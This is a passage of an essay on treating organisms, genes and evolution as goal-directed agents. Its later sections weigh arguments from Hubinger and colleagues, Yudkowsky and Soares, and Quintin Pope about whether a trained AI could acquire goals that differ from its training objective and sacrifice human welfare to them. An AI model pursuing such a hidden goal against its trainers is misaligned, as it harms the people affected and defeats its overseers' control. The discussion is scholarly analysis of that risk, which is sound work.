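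Evolution constantly involves this kind of comparison. If a mutation makes a bird prefer seeds to caterpillars, we can't use either the old utility function or the new one to judge whether the change was an improvement, but we can compare how many young the two kinds of bird raise. Schulz therefore limits the analogy to cases where we don't need to compare utility functions, or where something else, such as a measured physiological response, gives them a common scale.

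### The gene as an agent

When an organism lacks unity of purpose, it may be better to treat a gene as the agent. Okasha imagines a mouse gene that makes a mother kill any pups that don't carry it. Suppose four pups in a litter of eight carry the gene. If the mother kills none, half of each kind survive, so she raises four young, two of them carriers. If she kills the four non-carriers, the extra milk lets three of the carriers survive. She then raises only three young, but all three carry the gene. The gene can therefore spread even though it reduces the mother's reproductive success. If we described her as trying to leave more offspring, we would wrongly predict that she spares the non-carriers.

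Birch takes a similar view of shared risk in his review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. He sees a conflict of interest between the gene and the organism when selection favours individuals that accept fewer expected young to avoid such a risk.

He also warns that a gene's choices are more fictional than an animal's. A bird can eat a beetle today and a berry tomorrow, but a strand of DNA doesn't try out different versions of itself. When we say that a gene chose a version, we mean that carriers of that version left more copies than carriers of the others. Gardner, unlike Okasha, thinks the agent should be a particular piece of DNA, because some conflicts depend on whether a gene came from the mother or the father, and the same version can come from either.

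Lehmann and colleagues explain that, in the island model, a gene can be viewed as pursuing invasion fitness. But this gives the gene a consistent goal only if an uninvadable type exists. The simplified lizard game has no such type, because a rare mutant of one of the other colours can always spread. The gene's-eye view explains which version is increasing at any moment, but the versions still replace one another in a cycle.

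### Evolution as a designer of agents

Writers on AI mostly use a different comparison, in which people are agents with goals of their own and evolution is the process that produced them. This comparison doesn't require evolution to be a consistent chooser, and the argument depends on people not maximising fitness.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues compared evolution with machine-learning training in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). A training process searches for a program that scores well on some objective. That program may itself search for ways to achieve a goal, and its goal may match the training objective only in the situations that came up during training. In their example, evolution selected for fitness and produced human brains, which plan towards other ends. By contrast, they describe plants as following fixed rules that selection has tuned.

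In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the human taste for sweetness to argue that training an AI to behave well needn't make it want what its trainers want. People now satisfy that taste with sucralose, a sweetener that supplies almost no energy. Someone who knew only that selection had favoured getting energy would have struggled to predict this.

These arguments combine claims that need different evidence. One claim is that behaviour which served an objective in old conditions can fail to serve it in new ones. Observing what people do is enough to support this. If people who could raise more children use contraception to avoid having them, they aren't maximising offspring, whether or not their preferences fit an ordering. The bird that followed a rule when choosing among garden berries also supports the claim, even though its choices were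 circular.

The further claim that people pursue other goals, and don't merely repeat old habits, requires evidence that their behaviour adapts to the goal. Okasha (2022) describes two tests for animals that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food. The first test is whether it stops pressing when experimenters make the food unattractive. If it keeps pressing, it is acting from habit. The second is whether it learns a different action when that action starts to produce the food. Okasha considers the second test too demanding as a requirement for all goal-directed action. An animal could pass both without having a complete ranking of outcomes, or any attitude to most of them. Hubinger and colleagues make a stronger claim about what happens inside the agent, since a system can behave flexibly without searching through possible plans.

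Consistent preferences matter most for predictions about what an AI would give up to achieve its goal. We can't infer from people's fondness for sucralose that they would trade everything else for sweetness. A prediction that an AI would sacrifice human welfare to some odd goal needs an assumption about how it ranks the two, at least when they conflict. If training never included such conflicts, we may not be able to infer the ranking from the AI's earlier choices, just as we can't infer from a bird laying five eggs whether it would prefer two or nine.

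The AI researcher Quintin Pope raised a different objection in essays published in 2023. Evolution acts on genes, which influence how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding, but it cannot directly adjust what a person learns during life. Gradient training, by contrast, repeatedly changes the numbers inside an AI system that produce its behaviour. Pope also rejects the idea that our ancestors' lives were the training and modern life is the test, because someone who likes ice cream usually grew up eating it and so learned the taste in modern conditions. He considers learning within one lifetime the closer parallel to AI training.

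This weakens any attempt to infer from human history how likely a trained AI is to acquire the wrong goal, or how far that goal would be from the intended one. The general problem remains that if two AI systems give the same answers to every training example, their scores on those examples cannot show which will behave better elsewhere. Other features of the training method may favour one of them, but researchers would have to study AI systems to find out, because human evolution did not involve gradient training.

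An essay posted online in November 2025 rejects the assumption that selection tends to produce maximisers. It compares organisms with firms, which can survive on very low profits. Airlines kept only about 0.8% of their revenue as profit between 1945 and the end of the century. On this view, evolution mostly removes what fails and allows many ways of living. Organisms also help determine what counts as success, as when peahens' preference for large tails raises the fitness of males that have them.

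How far this is right depends on whether the alternatives compete for the same resources. If one lineage only replaces itself while a rival of the same initial size grows by 1% per generation, the rival will be about 20,000 times as numerous after 1,000 generations. If both need the same limited food, the first lineage will disappear long before then, even though it could have survived indefinitely on its own. Many types can coexist when they use different resources, as the specialists on small and large seeds did. But the essay's conclusion about goals doesn't follow from diversity alone. Animals of different species could each pursue fitness in their own way, and we would have to watch them in new conditions to find out whether they did.
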